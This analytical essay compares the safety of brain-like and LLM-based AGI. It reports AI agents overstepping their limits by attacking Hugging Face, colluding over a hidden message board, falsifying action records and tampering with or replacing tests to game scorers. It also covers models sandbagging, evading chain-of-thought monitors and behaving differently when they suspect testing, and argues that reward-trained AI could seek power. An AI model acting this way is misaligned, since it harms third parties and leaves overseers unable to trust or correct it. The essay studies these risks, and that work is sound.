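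A harsher penalty gives limited protection. With a 10-point penalty, inventing results raises the AI's expected score whenever the chance of getting caught is below about 15 per cent. With a 100-point penalty, it does so only when the chance is below about 2 per cent. The developers would then be safe from any AI that couldn't find a lie with a 98 per cent chance of success, but a more capable AI might find many such lies.

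Developers could also set traps by giving the AI what looks like an easy chance to cheat and punishing it for cheating. Byrnes thinks traps are useful as a check but wouldn't change what the AI wants. He compares the AI to a prisoner whom guards have repeatedly caught and punished for trying to escape. The prisoner has learned that his earlier plans were bad, but he still wants to escape, and he will leave if a riot opens the gates and a bus is waiting outside.

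### From cheating to seizing power

Byrnes argues that an AI that fakes a report could even come to want to take over the world, because having a copy of itself loose on the internet, with its own money and computing power, would help with almost any goal. The copy could run extra experiments for an AI that wanted to write a great paper, or blackmail the laboratory's staff for one that only wanted a high score. He admits that this argument isn't conclusive, because reinforcement learning often fails to find the best strategy.

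One reader thought Byrnes should therefore have said that these rewards might cause scheming, not that they are doomed to. Developers reward an AI for what it does over some limited period, the reader argued, so training should encourage a grab for power only if it brings reward within that period. Byrnes answered that people plan beyond the period over which they have been rewarded. His ten-year-old has a career plan for the next 30 years, three times as long as he has been alive. A child who enjoys climbing trees may also want to go to space, though he has never been rewarded for space travel. Byrnes expects an AI that has had many small successes at breaking rules to generalise in the same way.

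The child is a good example of how a desire can extend beyond the experience that produced it, but most children who like climbing trees don't become astronauts or even try to. Byrnes would say that his claim is only about what the AI would want, and that stopping it is a separate problem. Even so, the step from small cheats to wanting power looks like the weakest part of his argument, because it is a guess about how a learning algorithm that nobody has written would generalise.

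The same reader said that AIs supervising another AI needn't be perfect, only good enough that it can't systematically exploit them. The table supports this, since a light check that exposed 20 per cent of inventions would make honesty the best policy everywhere. But the check has to achieve that rate even for the lie that is easiest to get away with, and the AI will get better at finding such lies. Byrnes rewrote part of his post in response to the reader and conceded that AI assistants might keep a comparably powerful AI from sliding too far.

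He may also have become too confident. In *Self-dialogue*, a longer version of the argument published in February 2025, he wrote that he had long felt confused about whether brain-like AGI would scheme under such rewards, but by July he was calling all such rewards doomed.

### Why fixing problems as they appear might not work

Researchers usually deal with bad reward functions by trial and error. They run the agent, see it do something silly, change the reward and run it again. The computer scientists David Silver and Richard Sutton relied partly on this approach in their 2025 essay on an "era of experience", in which AIs would learn mainly from the results of their own actions. For example, a user who wanted to get fitter might have an AI whose reward depended on her heart rate, sleep and steps, and her feedback would correct the reward if it went wrong.

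Byrnes replied in his own post that the plan leaves the alignment problem unsolved. Trial and error has worked so far because the agents' mistakes were visible, but it stops working when an agent is capable enough to behave well until it no longer has to. The fitness AI's user might complain when it nags her but not when it quietly alters the step count, so her feedback would teach it to alter the count.

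A brain-like AGI would also keep learning, so experience would usually correct its mistakes about which plans are rewarding, just as someone who buys stale bread learns to avoid that bakery. But the correction would come too late if the AGI had already copied itself out of the laboratory or rewritten its own reward function. It could also protect a desire by avoiding whatever would change it, much as a person refuses an addictive drug because she doesn't want to start wanting it.

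Continual learning also makes supervision harder. Suppose an AI has spent six months building a company, and a weaker AI that developers trust checks one in every thousand of its decisions. Byrnes argues that the supervisor couldn't judge even one of those decisions without learning most of what the first AI had learned. By then, the same experience might have changed the supervisor's own motives. The argument seems overstated, since human auditors catch fraud at companies they could never run. But auditors are best at finding things like missing money, and much worse at telling whether a plausible strategy has a hidden purpose.

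### Why brain-like AGI might be easier to align

Byrnes himself makes much of the case against his pessimism. The human brain runs a powerful reinforcement learning algorithm, and it regularly produces people who keep promises when nobody is watching. The reward function behind this behavior has to fit in the genome. He guesses that the part responsible for compassion and following norms would take dozens to hundreds of lines of readable code. If so, researchers might be able to find that part, understand it and write something similar.

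Programmers would also have more control than evolution did. Evolution could select only for genes that left more descendants. Those genes built drives such as hunger and lust, which then shaped what people wanted. Pessimists often point out that evolution selected for reproduction and got people who use contraception. Byrnes thinks this comparison is too gloomy because AGI designers would write the drives themselves, so there would be one fewer step where things could go wrong. LLM developers lack this direct control because an LLM's character comes from a vast body of text, and they can adjust it only afterwards.

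Much of Byrnes's research is on how the brain's social drives work. In his rough sketch, innate circuits respond to simple signs of another person, such as a human voice. The cortex learns to predict when these circuits will respond, and it makes the same prediction when someone thinks about a friend. The Steering Subsystem can therefore detect, very crudely, that the current thought is about a person. If the thought also involves the friend being in pain, it can make the thought unpleasant, even when nobody sees what the thinker does.

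A reward of this kind depends partly on what the system is thinking, so it isn't behaviorist. In the lab report example, suppose the AI loses 2 points for the thought of deceiving the grader, whether or not anyone finds out. Inventing results under a light check now earns 0.35 points on average and honesty earns 1, so the AI no longer gains from working out which check is coming.

Neuroscientists who want to help with AI have mostly studied how the brain learns. In his Asterisk essay *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Adam Marblestone, who runs the non-profit Convergent Research, argues that they should study the Steering Subsystem more, because it somehow gets a powerful learner to care about things that evolution couldn't have described in advance. Byrnes made a similar appeal in December 2025, when he called for a field of reward function design.

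He also thinks a wider range of motivations would be safe than some pessimists suppose. An AGI that cared only about how the world ended up might lock its owner somewhere safe, gather as much power as possible and hand it over to her at the end. An AGI that wanted its owner to stay in charge the whole time would have to let her correct it. People have many desires of this second kind, such as wanting to be a good friend. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* objected that such desires can be fragile, since an AI that merely disliked committing murder itself might build a successor willing to do it. Byrnes replied that someone who builds a robot to kill you is still being a bad friend, though he wasn't sure an AI would see it that way.

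Existing safety methods might help too. Ryan Greenblatt, who also expects a slower takeoff than Byrnes does, thinks researchers could fairly easily apply three of them to brain-like AGI: training on human ratings, tools for reading a network's internal workings, and methods for containing an AI they don't trust. Byrnes doubts that ratings would work as well. They work on LLMs because they only adjust behaviour that imitation has already made sensible. A brain-like AGI would have to learn all its behaviour from rewards, so ratings would have to shape far more of it. Greenblatt's case is better for the other two methods, which depend less on how the AI learned its behaviour.

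### Can human kindness be copied?

Human kindness is evidence that a brain-like algorithm can produce good motives when combined with a particular set of drives, but builders may leave those drives out. Psychopaths can plan, learn, and often work out what other people are feeling, so intelligence doesn't seem to require compassion. A laboratory could reproduce the cortex's learning method, find that it solved hard problems, and have no commercial reason to spend years reproducing the drives that depend on the hypothalamus.

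Byrnes expects such systems to be profitable until they turn on their owners. An AGI that only pretended to care about its customers would still do good work while that was in its interest. Market pressure would eliminate obvious lying and rudeness but might not change the AGI's underlying motives.

Copying all the human drives would also be a mistake, because they include drives for status and revenge. The mechanism Byrnes sketches for compassion can also work in reverse, making an enemy's pain pleasant. Designers would want the compassion without the spite, but nobody knows how far the two can be separated, or how separating them would affect the rest of a person's character.

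Even people's good drives operate under easier conditions than they would in an AGI, because most people live among others who are about as strong as they are and can punish them for behaving badly. People have behaved much worse without those limits, as Joseph Stalin did. Slave owners could be devoted to their own families, and people who love their dogs eat animals that have lived in miserable conditions. An AGI that could copy itself and outthink everyone would have more power over people than any dictator has had, so it would need to be much kinder than the average human to be safe.

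An AI can also learn to game a reward that depends on its thoughts. A reader of Byrnes's post on scheming pointed out that "follow the rules unless you can get away with it" might describe these rewards too, because an AI could learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity. People do something similar when they call a bribe a gift and stop feeling bad about it. If the AI in the earlier example learned to think of invented results as "reasonable estimates", the 2-point penalty might disappear. Byrnes partly agreed, and noted that rewarding an AI for curiosity isn't behaviorist either but makes alignment harder. He hopes that some non-behaviorist rewards will avoid the problem, but he hasn't shown that any do.

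Humans are a reason to hope that a good reward function exists, but a much weaker reason to expect that the first people to build a brain-like AGI will have one.

### What Astera means by safe

When McCaleb announced that George was joining Astera, he said the aim was "safe, efficient and aligned AGI". He wrote that nobody knows how to keep an AI's goals in line with human values when circumstances change, and suggested that biological principles could lead to systems "more naturally aligned with how humans think and perceive".

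That phrase conflates how a mind works with what it wants. A con artist succeeds partly because he thinks and perceives very much as his victims do, but his goals conflict with theirs.

McCaleb gave another reason in *This Crypto Billionaire Wants To Use The Human Brain As A Blueprint*, saying that people would have a better chance of understanding an AI that worked like a brain than one that was an alien mathematical object. George also hopes for more transparent and controllable systems. They may be right if a brain-like system keeps an orderly model of objects, people and causes, because researchers might then be able to inspect its plans. But neuroscientists currently can't read a person's long-term intentions from her neurons, whereas an LLM at least writes out some of its reasoning in English.

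The six research problems Astera lists for its AI programme cover learning from experience, working out which actions led to a reward, planning, reasoning, models of the world and the structure of the neocortex. None of them concerns what the reward should be. McCaleb told Forbes that transformers lack motivation, planning and decision-making, so he presumably expects his researchers to add motivation.

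Astera's *Neuro & AGI* acknowledges "a real risk" that AI could destroy what humans care about, and names AI safety as one of three efforts, alongside neuroscience and brain-inspired AI. Astera also funds Byrnes to work on the question missing from the list. But its claim that its approach is safer is so far only a hope, because the design doesn't exist yet, and its published research plan would do more to make the system capable than to make it kind.

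### Can safety wait until the systems exist?

George (2016) wrote in Fortune that superintelligent AI could help solve climate change and cure diseases, and that media hype shouldn't distract people from this. He didn't dismiss safety, and mentioned that his company had contributed to an open letter and a research agenda covering subjects from the law on self-driving cars to software verification.

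In The Trajectory's *Dileep George* (2024), a podcast interview titled "Keep Strong AI as a Tool, Not a Successor", George said "we are building this for the service of humanity". He accepted that people could build AI in a way that made humans obsolete, but he saw no reason to and didn't want to. He also expected AGI to develop gradually enough for people to notice problems and adapt.

Byrnes wrote George a long public reply. Both think that LLMs are the wrong algorithm for AGI and that the cortex runs a largely uniform learning algorithm, and neither was keen on governments regulating large training runs. Byrnes asked George to help find out how to give a brain-like AGI good motives before finishing the work on how it learns.

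Byrnes addressed the idea of keeping AI as a tool by asking whether AGIs would eventually found and run almost all companies. If they could do it well, someone would start a hundred thousand businesses at once and leave the AGIs in charge. A rival who insisted on understanding every decision would be slower and lose. George's wish to build a tool doesn't determine what other people will do with the algorithm, particularly if Astera publishes it.

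Byrnes replied to the point about adapting that danger can grow steadily without the visible problems growing with it, just as people plotting a coup usually wait until they expect to win. He added that having the system available to study doesn't guarantee a quick solution, since cancer is still hard to cure even though doctors have always had patients to study.

George's position is stronger than this suggests. Engineers learned most of what they know about safe aircraft and reactors from machines that existed, and a theory of motivation worked out in advance could be wrong in ways that only a working system would reveal. Byrnes says that having no scheming AI to experiment on doesn't hold him back. That may be true of his work on the brain, but someone will eventually have to test the result. His sketch of compassion also depends on what the cortex learns to predict, so the two halves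 of the problem can't be wholly separate.

Still, wrongly leaving motives until last would be much worse than wrongly working on them first. If George is right, working on motives first delays brain-like AGI and its benefits somewhat. But if Byrnes is right, researchers who leave motives until last may get only one attempt at them. To justify waiting, George would need to be quite confident that takeoff will be slow and visible, and takeoff is too uncertain for that.

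### What existing agents can show

Brain-like AGI doesn't exist yet, so researchers have to rely on evidence from existing reinforcement learning agents. These agents have a long record of exploiting their reward functions. A program rewarded for not losing at Tetris paused the game forever. An agent steering a boat in a racing game got a high score in a way its designers hadn't intended. Coding AIs have passed tests by replacing them with a line that always reports success.

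This is strong evidence that capable programmers write reward functions with loopholes and that agents find them, but it isn't evidence of scheming. The Tetris program didn't know it had a programmer, so it couldn't have been trying to deceive one. Language models are somewhat closer to being evidence of scheming, because they know about people and about training, and Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* reports early signs that some have motives resembling a desire for reward. But their motives also come partly from imitation, so it is hard to say which part a brain-like system would share.

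Byrnes isn't reassured by the harmlessness of most current agents. If developers train an LLM too hard on a flawed reward, it may just print "bean" over and over. He expects a better learning algorithm with the same reward to pursue some strange goal intelligently. His view is consistent, since a loophole matters more when a more capable agent finds it. But it also means that bad behaviour by today's agents supports his view, while hardly any good behaviour could count against it.

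Better experiments are possible. A commenter on *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* suggested building small simulated worlds in which an agent has to use some information but ignore other information, as a coding AI should if it sees the tests. Researchers could then try many rewards, including ones that penalise particular patterns of activity inside the network, and record how quickly each agent starts cheating, if at all. A reward that failed even with a simple agent would be a poor candidate for an AGI, though one that worked might still fail in something far more capable. Researchers could run these experiments without first discovering the cortex's algorithm.

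## How safe has the LLM-based path proved so far?

The record is mixed. No LLM has caused a catastrophe, and when models have misbehaved, people could often work out why by reading what the models wrote as they worked. But in July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents (LLMs that use tools to carry out tasks) attacked another company without anyone at OpenAI telling them to. The model OpenAI released in September was also harder to monitor than its predecessor.

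### Why LLMs looked safer in 2023

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) argued in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* that LLMs had made it much less likely that people would lose control of AGI. They were writing about "language agents", programs that call an LLM repeatedly and keep their goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences in a file. The LLM reads the relevant sentences, works out what to do next and adds the result to the file. In Smallville, a simulated village that researchers built in 2023, an agent called Sam Moore had the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking the other villagers for their votes.

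An agent like this gets its goal in plain language, which avoids a common problem with reward functions. In one experiment, researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, so they rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The agent flipped the red brick over instead of stacking it. Someone using a language agent would tell it to put the red brick on the blue one, and the LLM has enough information about Lego to rule out flipping the brick.

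Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also thought people could read an agent's plans and stop the dangerous ones, perhaps with a weaker AI doing most of the reading. Other safety researchers argued that an LLM trained on human writing tends to take steps a person might take, so it should avoid plans most people would find unacceptable.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini put numbers on their argument by adjusting an earlier estimate by Carlsmith. He had multiplied the probabilities of four statements, each conditional on AGI existing and on the statements above it being true. They showed how the result would change if language agents reduced the first three probabilities by a lot or by a little.

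| Statement | Carlsmith | Large reductions | Small reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| Some AGIs seek power | 65% | 32.5% | 49% |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All four | 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

The sizes of the reductions are guesses, as they more or less admit, but the table helps show which estimates depend on which assumptions. The estimate in the third row falls because people can read the agents' plans and intervene. If reading the plans didn't help, that estimate would go back to 40 per cent, and the totals would be 0.5 and 3.7 per cent. If agents also ignored their plain-language goals, there would be little reason to move from Carlsmith's 10 per cent.

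The estimate covers only loss of control. Yum, a critic, worried that well-aligned AI would be more useful to people who want to do harm. Kirk-Giannini replied that he and Goldstein had made no claim about misuse.

Other critics in 2023 doubted that agents would stay like this. They expected companies to train agents directly on whether they completed long tasks, which would make the agents less likely to behave like the people in their training text. Developers now rely much more on that kind of training.

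### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. Over the next five days, they sent more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

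OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days at the company investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is the researcher who disputed Byrnes's account of takeoff.

The trouble began when agents were given impossible tasks and started looking for ways to cheat. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed an automated scorer would check how they had got them, so they looked for a way to fool it. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a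 check.

The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined in because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly took part. At least one declined because it judged the activity malicious.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. That looks more like group loyalty than a desire for reward, though many believed they had already ruined their own chances of success and so had little to lose. Some may also have treated messages from other agents as instructions, since an OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases.

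About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of an unusually persistent research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The other 5 per cent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was available to the public, although OpenAI had switched off some of that model's safeguards for the test.

The incident gives some support to Byrnes's claim that an AI that cheats on small things may come to seek power. The agents began by trying to pass a test, and within days they had administrator access to part of OpenAI's own systems. But they seem to have wanted that access to help them pass the test. In every case the investigators saw where the agents wrote about tampering with records, they were trying to deceive the automated scorer, not people. Nobody knows whether the agents would have gone further, because OpenAI and the investigators had agreed that the investigation would not cover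 that question or how the behaviour arose in training.

There have been other such incidents. METR has recorded 44 cases in which leading companies' agents defied what their users wanted, escaped from a test or made up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### Understanding an instruction isn't the same as following it

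Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini were right that LLMs would understand plain instructions. The ExploitGym instructions made it clear that agents should use only the specified flaw, and the agents discussed this rule at length while looking for ways round it. Unlike the Lego agent, they knew what people wanted. Byrnes described a gap in brain-like AGI between knowing what someone wants and caring whether they get it, and that gap has now appeared in LLMs.

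Clear instructions still help a great deal. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released in September, on difficult hacking tasks where other AIs simulated the internet. Astra attacked software outside the task in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4 per cent) when they ruled it out more explicitly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical document published with the model, reports both results.

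Changing the wording achieved an impressive thirtyfold reduction, and no such change would have worked on the Lego agent. But safety then depends on people thinking of the right thing to forbid. According to the document, Astra also often asked for permission, and in 27 per cent of cases went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

Astra often wrote in its chain of thought that the test might be a simulation, and it sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. This may have changed how it behaved. The result would be much less worrying if Astra attacked only what it had correctly identified as fake. AISI doesn't yet know how much this mattered, and notes that in earlier incidents other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before doing something out of bounds.

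### Can people still read the reasoning?

The Hugging Face investigation is good evidence that readable reasoning is valuable. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full chains of thought, and could see agents recognise that the attack was wrong and then join in. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified records of the agents' actions. But the agents showed no interest in disguising their thoughts, and one wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?"

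*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why so much of an LLM's reasoning can be read. A transformer can pass a result from its last layer back to its first only by writing a token, so it has to do any long piece of reasoning partly in writing. By default it writes in something like ordinary English, because it learned from human text. Models also often write out their reasoning when they don't need to, but this is only a habit and so a less reliable protection.

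The more reasoning a model can do without writing it down, the harder it is to monitor, even if it isn't trying to hide anything. Suppose a model can do 10 steps of reasoning between one token and the next. To make a plan that takes 100 steps, it has to write down intermediate results at least nine times, and each time a monitor has a chance to notice a problem. A later model that can do 100 steps at once can make the same plan without writing anything down.

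Korbak and colleagues called this opportunity for monitoring "fragile". They warned that models might drift away from readable English if developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning that rewards only final answers. Training a model to produce reasoning that looks good could also make that reasoning more misleading, and new designs might let models reason without words. The paper's many authors included Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI.

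Fourteen months later, OpenAI reported that monitors were substantially less able to detect Astra's misbehaviour from its chain of thought. Astra tends to write less reasoning than earlier models and can do far more without writing any. AISI's tests suggest that the tasks it can do without written reasoning may be about ten times longer than before.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) from coverage (whether the reasoning includes what led to the answer). Astra's problem is mostly coverage. Its chains of thought are often short or empty, and leave out the evidence a monitor needs. When it writes longer ones, most of the gap with Sol closes.

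In two of OpenAI's tests, OpenAI changed the task in a way that shifted Astra's answers, but the written reasoning still justified those answers as if the change had played no part. Other researchers had found much the same problem in GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude in 2023. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini weren't worried, partly because they couldn't reproduce the problem with GPT-4, but they may have dismissed it too quickly.

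Astra is also much better than Sol or the earlier GPT-5.5 at controlling what its chain of thought contains. OpenAI measured this by giving models ordinary exam questions with an extra instruction about how to reason, such as using only lower-case letters. When chains of thought were about 1,000 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. A model that can control its reasoning this well might also be able to leave out something incriminating.

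When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded, and it could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing. But OpenAI found that Astra couldn't hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text, so the risk may be mostly confined to tasks it can do without writing out its reasoning. In a sabotage test, a monitor that was designed to catch as much as possible and could see Astra's actions as well as its reasoning missed almost nothing. People can therefore still monitor Astra, but they have to rely more on what it does and less on what it writes. Monitoring its actions works better for detecting deleted files than deliberately poor research, which looks a lot like honest failure.

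Astra's design is another concern. Fortune (2026) reports that the model uses "looped" transformers, which pass information through some of the same layers repeatedly and so allow more reasoning between tokens. OpenAI is quite confident that this didn't cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. Several safety researchers were still alarmed, because they expected other companies to copy the technique and take it further. Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

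### Are newer models better behaved?

Astra is harder to monitor, but it did much better than Sol on most tests of behaviour. OpenAI ran all the tests below except the last, which came from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception.

| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a refusal by an automatic safety reviewer | 5% | 0% |
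| Worked round a warning or a block on access | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused harm in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Did something seriously wrong in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Falsified data in a simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% |

The planted-target test is the most relevant to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI built it afterwards, using the hardest ExploitGym problems. Sol attacked the target in more than half the runs, while Astra kept working on the assigned problem, despite solving it only 1.3 per cent of the time. OpenAI says it didn't train Astra on such traps, though it did penalise cheating on other tasks. If that's true, Astra learned something more general than how to pass this test.

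The coding result comes from 54,218 real tasks that OpenAI staff gave AI agents. OpenAI replayed the last part of each task with both models and used a monitor to detect serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking. The monitor flagged Sol 73 times and Astra 34 times. But it relied partly on the models' chains of thought, and Astra's are less informative. If the monitor's detection rate for Astra was less than half its rate for Sol, the improvement would disappear. Such a gap seems unlikely for deletions, which are visible in a model's actions, but more likely for misbehaviour that depends on intent.

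Even at the lower rate of 0.063 per cent, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 serious flags. Some of Astra's behaviour in these replays resembled what the agents did in July, though on a smaller scale. In one case, a user asked it to find out why people were getting duplicate notifications, and it took a secret access key from a running service and used it to read messages.

Models that know they are being tested may behave better than they otherwise would. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples at a high reasoning setting, and in 50.6 per cent at the highest. Apollo also had only three days to test Astra, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. In the coding replays, Astra showed awareness of being tested in only 9.6 per cent of cases. When OpenAI removed the cases where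 either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol.

Based on OpenAI's results, Astra is probably better behaved in everyday office and coding work. This is less certain for hard tasks where it has run out of legitimate options. Astra never attacked the planted target in OpenAI's test, but it did attack software outside its task in some of AISI's simulations.

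### Learning from failures before they become disasters

People discovered, stopped and studied the Hugging Face attack. This is an advantage of the LLM-based path, because Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to arrive suddenly, and there might then be no earlier failures to learn from. OpenAI used to monitor its staff's coding agents and many of its training runs, and now monitors every use of Astra that involves tools, including tests and use by outside customers. METR's review of Anthropic's July models also depended on having systems to examine.

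But even if people can learn from failures, they may not do so in time. OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, two months before the attack. The agents in July also didn't try very hard to hide from people. A more capable group with the same motives might have left fewer traces, so people noticing this failure is only weak evidence that they would notice a worse one.

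The investigation was also limited because OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine and could remove confidential material from their report. Wijk and colleagues praised the company's openness and said they had noted in the report any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also admitted they worried that harsh treatment might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders. METR wants investigators to have much broader access in future, including to the models involved and their training data.

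### LLMs as safety researchers

LLMs might also make the LLM-based path safer by doing some of the safety research. Wijk and colleagues had six days to study more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they used copies of Sol to do most of the reading. They used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided for free, and said that a similar investigation would otherwise have been completely infeasible in the time.

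Sol wasn't a very good investigator. It missed a large amount of data when making one chart, and another copy of Sol invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as innocent, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes.

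They also couldn't rule out that Sol had lied to them. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and reading about agents helping each other might have encouraged it to do the same. They found no specific case of lying but weren't confident they would have noticed one.

Results for Astra are more encouraging. AISI found no cases of Astra sabotaging safety research without being asked, and very few of it refusing to help. In Apollo's test, which simulated research on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. When the instructions explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare, Astra falsified no data in 20,000 runs.

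LLMs can already speed up safety work that consists of searching and sorting, as long as people check the results. They are much less useful for deciding what to look for, as METR found when it asked models to design evaluations. An LLM that could decide this well would also be much better at AI research in general, and people would have more trouble checking its work.

### Would an LLM-based AGI keep these advantages?

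Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought that if the LLM inside an agent developed goals of its own, it would have great difficulty acting on them. Nobody would have told the LLM that its answers were controlling an agent. Its weights wouldn't change while the agent was running, so to save a secret plan for later, it would have to put the plan in a file that people could read.

These protections are weaker now that developers train LLMs to act as agents and the models often recognise when someone is testing them. If developers add continual learning, a model could store what it learns in its weights, where nobody knows how to read it reliably. Readable files protect us only if somebody reads them, and the agents' message board was full of readable plans.

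Reinforcement learning may be weakening the protections further. OpenAI found that Astra's control over its chain of thought increased during this stage of training, which it hadn't seen in earlier models. OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't directly reward Astra for what the reasoning looked like, and it is still investigating the cause. Astra's ability to work without written reasoning grew at the same time, so the increase in control may simply come with greater capability, which would be harder to fix than a mistake in training.

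Reinforcement learning doesn't always make behaviour worse, though. OpenAI says it made Astra better aligned partly by changing how it graded the model during reinforcement learning. Byrnes expects an LLM to lose most of its safety advantage on the way to AGI. The fall in monitorability fits that prediction, but the improvement in everyday behaviour doesn't, at least so far. But people increasingly need good monitoring to tell whether the behaviour has really improved.

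This makes it risky to rely on the record of today's LLMs when comparing LLM-based AGI with brain-like AGI. Sol and Astra show that developers can make a capable LLM fairly well behaved most of the time and learn from its misbehavior. An LLM-based AGI might do most of its reasoning silently and keep learning after release, in which case it would lack much of what made those models easier to study. It might still have picked up some decency from human writing, which a brain-like AGI wouldn't get by default, but nobody has measured how much of that decency survives very heavy reinforcement learning.

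Developers could try to keep more of these advantages. Korbak and colleagues suggest going back to an earlier version of a model if it becomes harder to monitor during training, and thinking carefully before adopting a design that hides its reasoning. OpenAI says it will not let monitoring get worse beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that its models are aligned. In 2023, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought the safest way to AGI might be to keep an LLM about as capable as GPT-4 and give it better memory and tools. Companies have kept building stronger LLMs instead, because their customers want them. A company that gave up a more efficient design to keep its model's reasoning readable would also risk losing customers to a competitor that didn't.

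## If LLM-based AGI comes first, does the order still matter?

The order probably matters, but LLM-based AGI coming first would help only if it left people much better prepared for brain-like AGI. An LLM-based AGI could do research, so it might find the cortex's algorithm within a few years. If it did, people would face the dangers of both kinds of AGI, one after the other.

Some people conclude that the order hardly matters, because the second kind would follow so soon after the first. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes considers a version of this objection, which holds that if superintelligence needs a new paradigm, LLM agents will discover it, so it is just a later step in the familiar scenario of AIs speeding up AI research.

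Byrnes gives two replies. First, he expects LLMs to help people find the new paradigm only in the way that Google and PyTorch, a programming toolkit for neural networks, already do. He mentions a poll in which his followers on X rated LLMs a bigger help to programmers than code editors, though a substantial minority disagreed. Second, he isn't sure he cares who makes the discovery. He considers the period before the new paradigm a lesser problem, which most alignment researchers are already working on, and he wants to prepare for what comes after.

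The first reply doesn't help decide which AGI should come first, because if LLMs never become more than tools, there will be no LLM-based AGI. The second is a good reason for Byrnes to work on what he does. But LLM-based AGI would change the world in which brain-like AGI arrived, so even someone who cares only about the danger from brain-like AGI should care whether LLM-based AGI comes first.

### Could LLMs find the next paradigm?

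Scott Alexander expects AIs to speed up the search. He also argues in Astral Codex Ten that the big laboratories already have proposals for new paradigms. If LLMs stopped improving, he would expect a few months of confusion while the laboratories tried these proposals, and then progress would resume. Ryan Greenblatt, replying to *Foom & Doom 1*, doubts that researchers will get a rough outline of the brain's algorithm and then quickly fill in the rest from the neuroscience literature. He thinks this is especially unlikely before AIs can automate AI research, which suggests he would find it less unlikely afterwards.

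The evidence so far comes from much smaller problems. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) put an LLM in charge of improving an unusual image-recognition network, which they chose so that the standard tricks wouldn't apply. Over ten weeks, the agent designed, coded and interpreted about 100 experiments. One early idea produced about 80 per cent of the improvement on a standard test with small pictures. The agent then got stuck for dozens of experiments, and resumed progress around the time the researchers gave it access to published papers.

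The agent rediscovered several well-known results and overturned a standard design choice that didn't suit this network. It was worse at radical ideas. When the researchers asked for bolder proposals and listed five possible directions as examples, the agent tried versions of all five.

Safdar and Saadeldin mostly blame the agent's caution on their own procedure, which kept a change only if the result beat the best network so far. This is a bad way to look for a new paradigm, because an early cortex-like algorithm would almost certainly do worse than a well-tuned LLM on ordinary tests and be discarded. The researchers suggest setting aside some experiments for long shots and letting rival designs develop side by side. That might work, but they studied only one run of one agent.

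Other projects also show LLMs improving existing methods. In *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026), agents found better variants of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method for training LLMs, though the tests were mostly in mathematics. *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (2026) describes another system for designing networks, and argues that the deeper challenge is deciding which fundamentally new idea to try next, and on what evidence.

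Today's LLMs haven't shown that they can find a new paradigm. But an LLM-based AGI could, by definition, do the work of a research organisation, and that presumably includes Astera's search for the cortex's algorithm.

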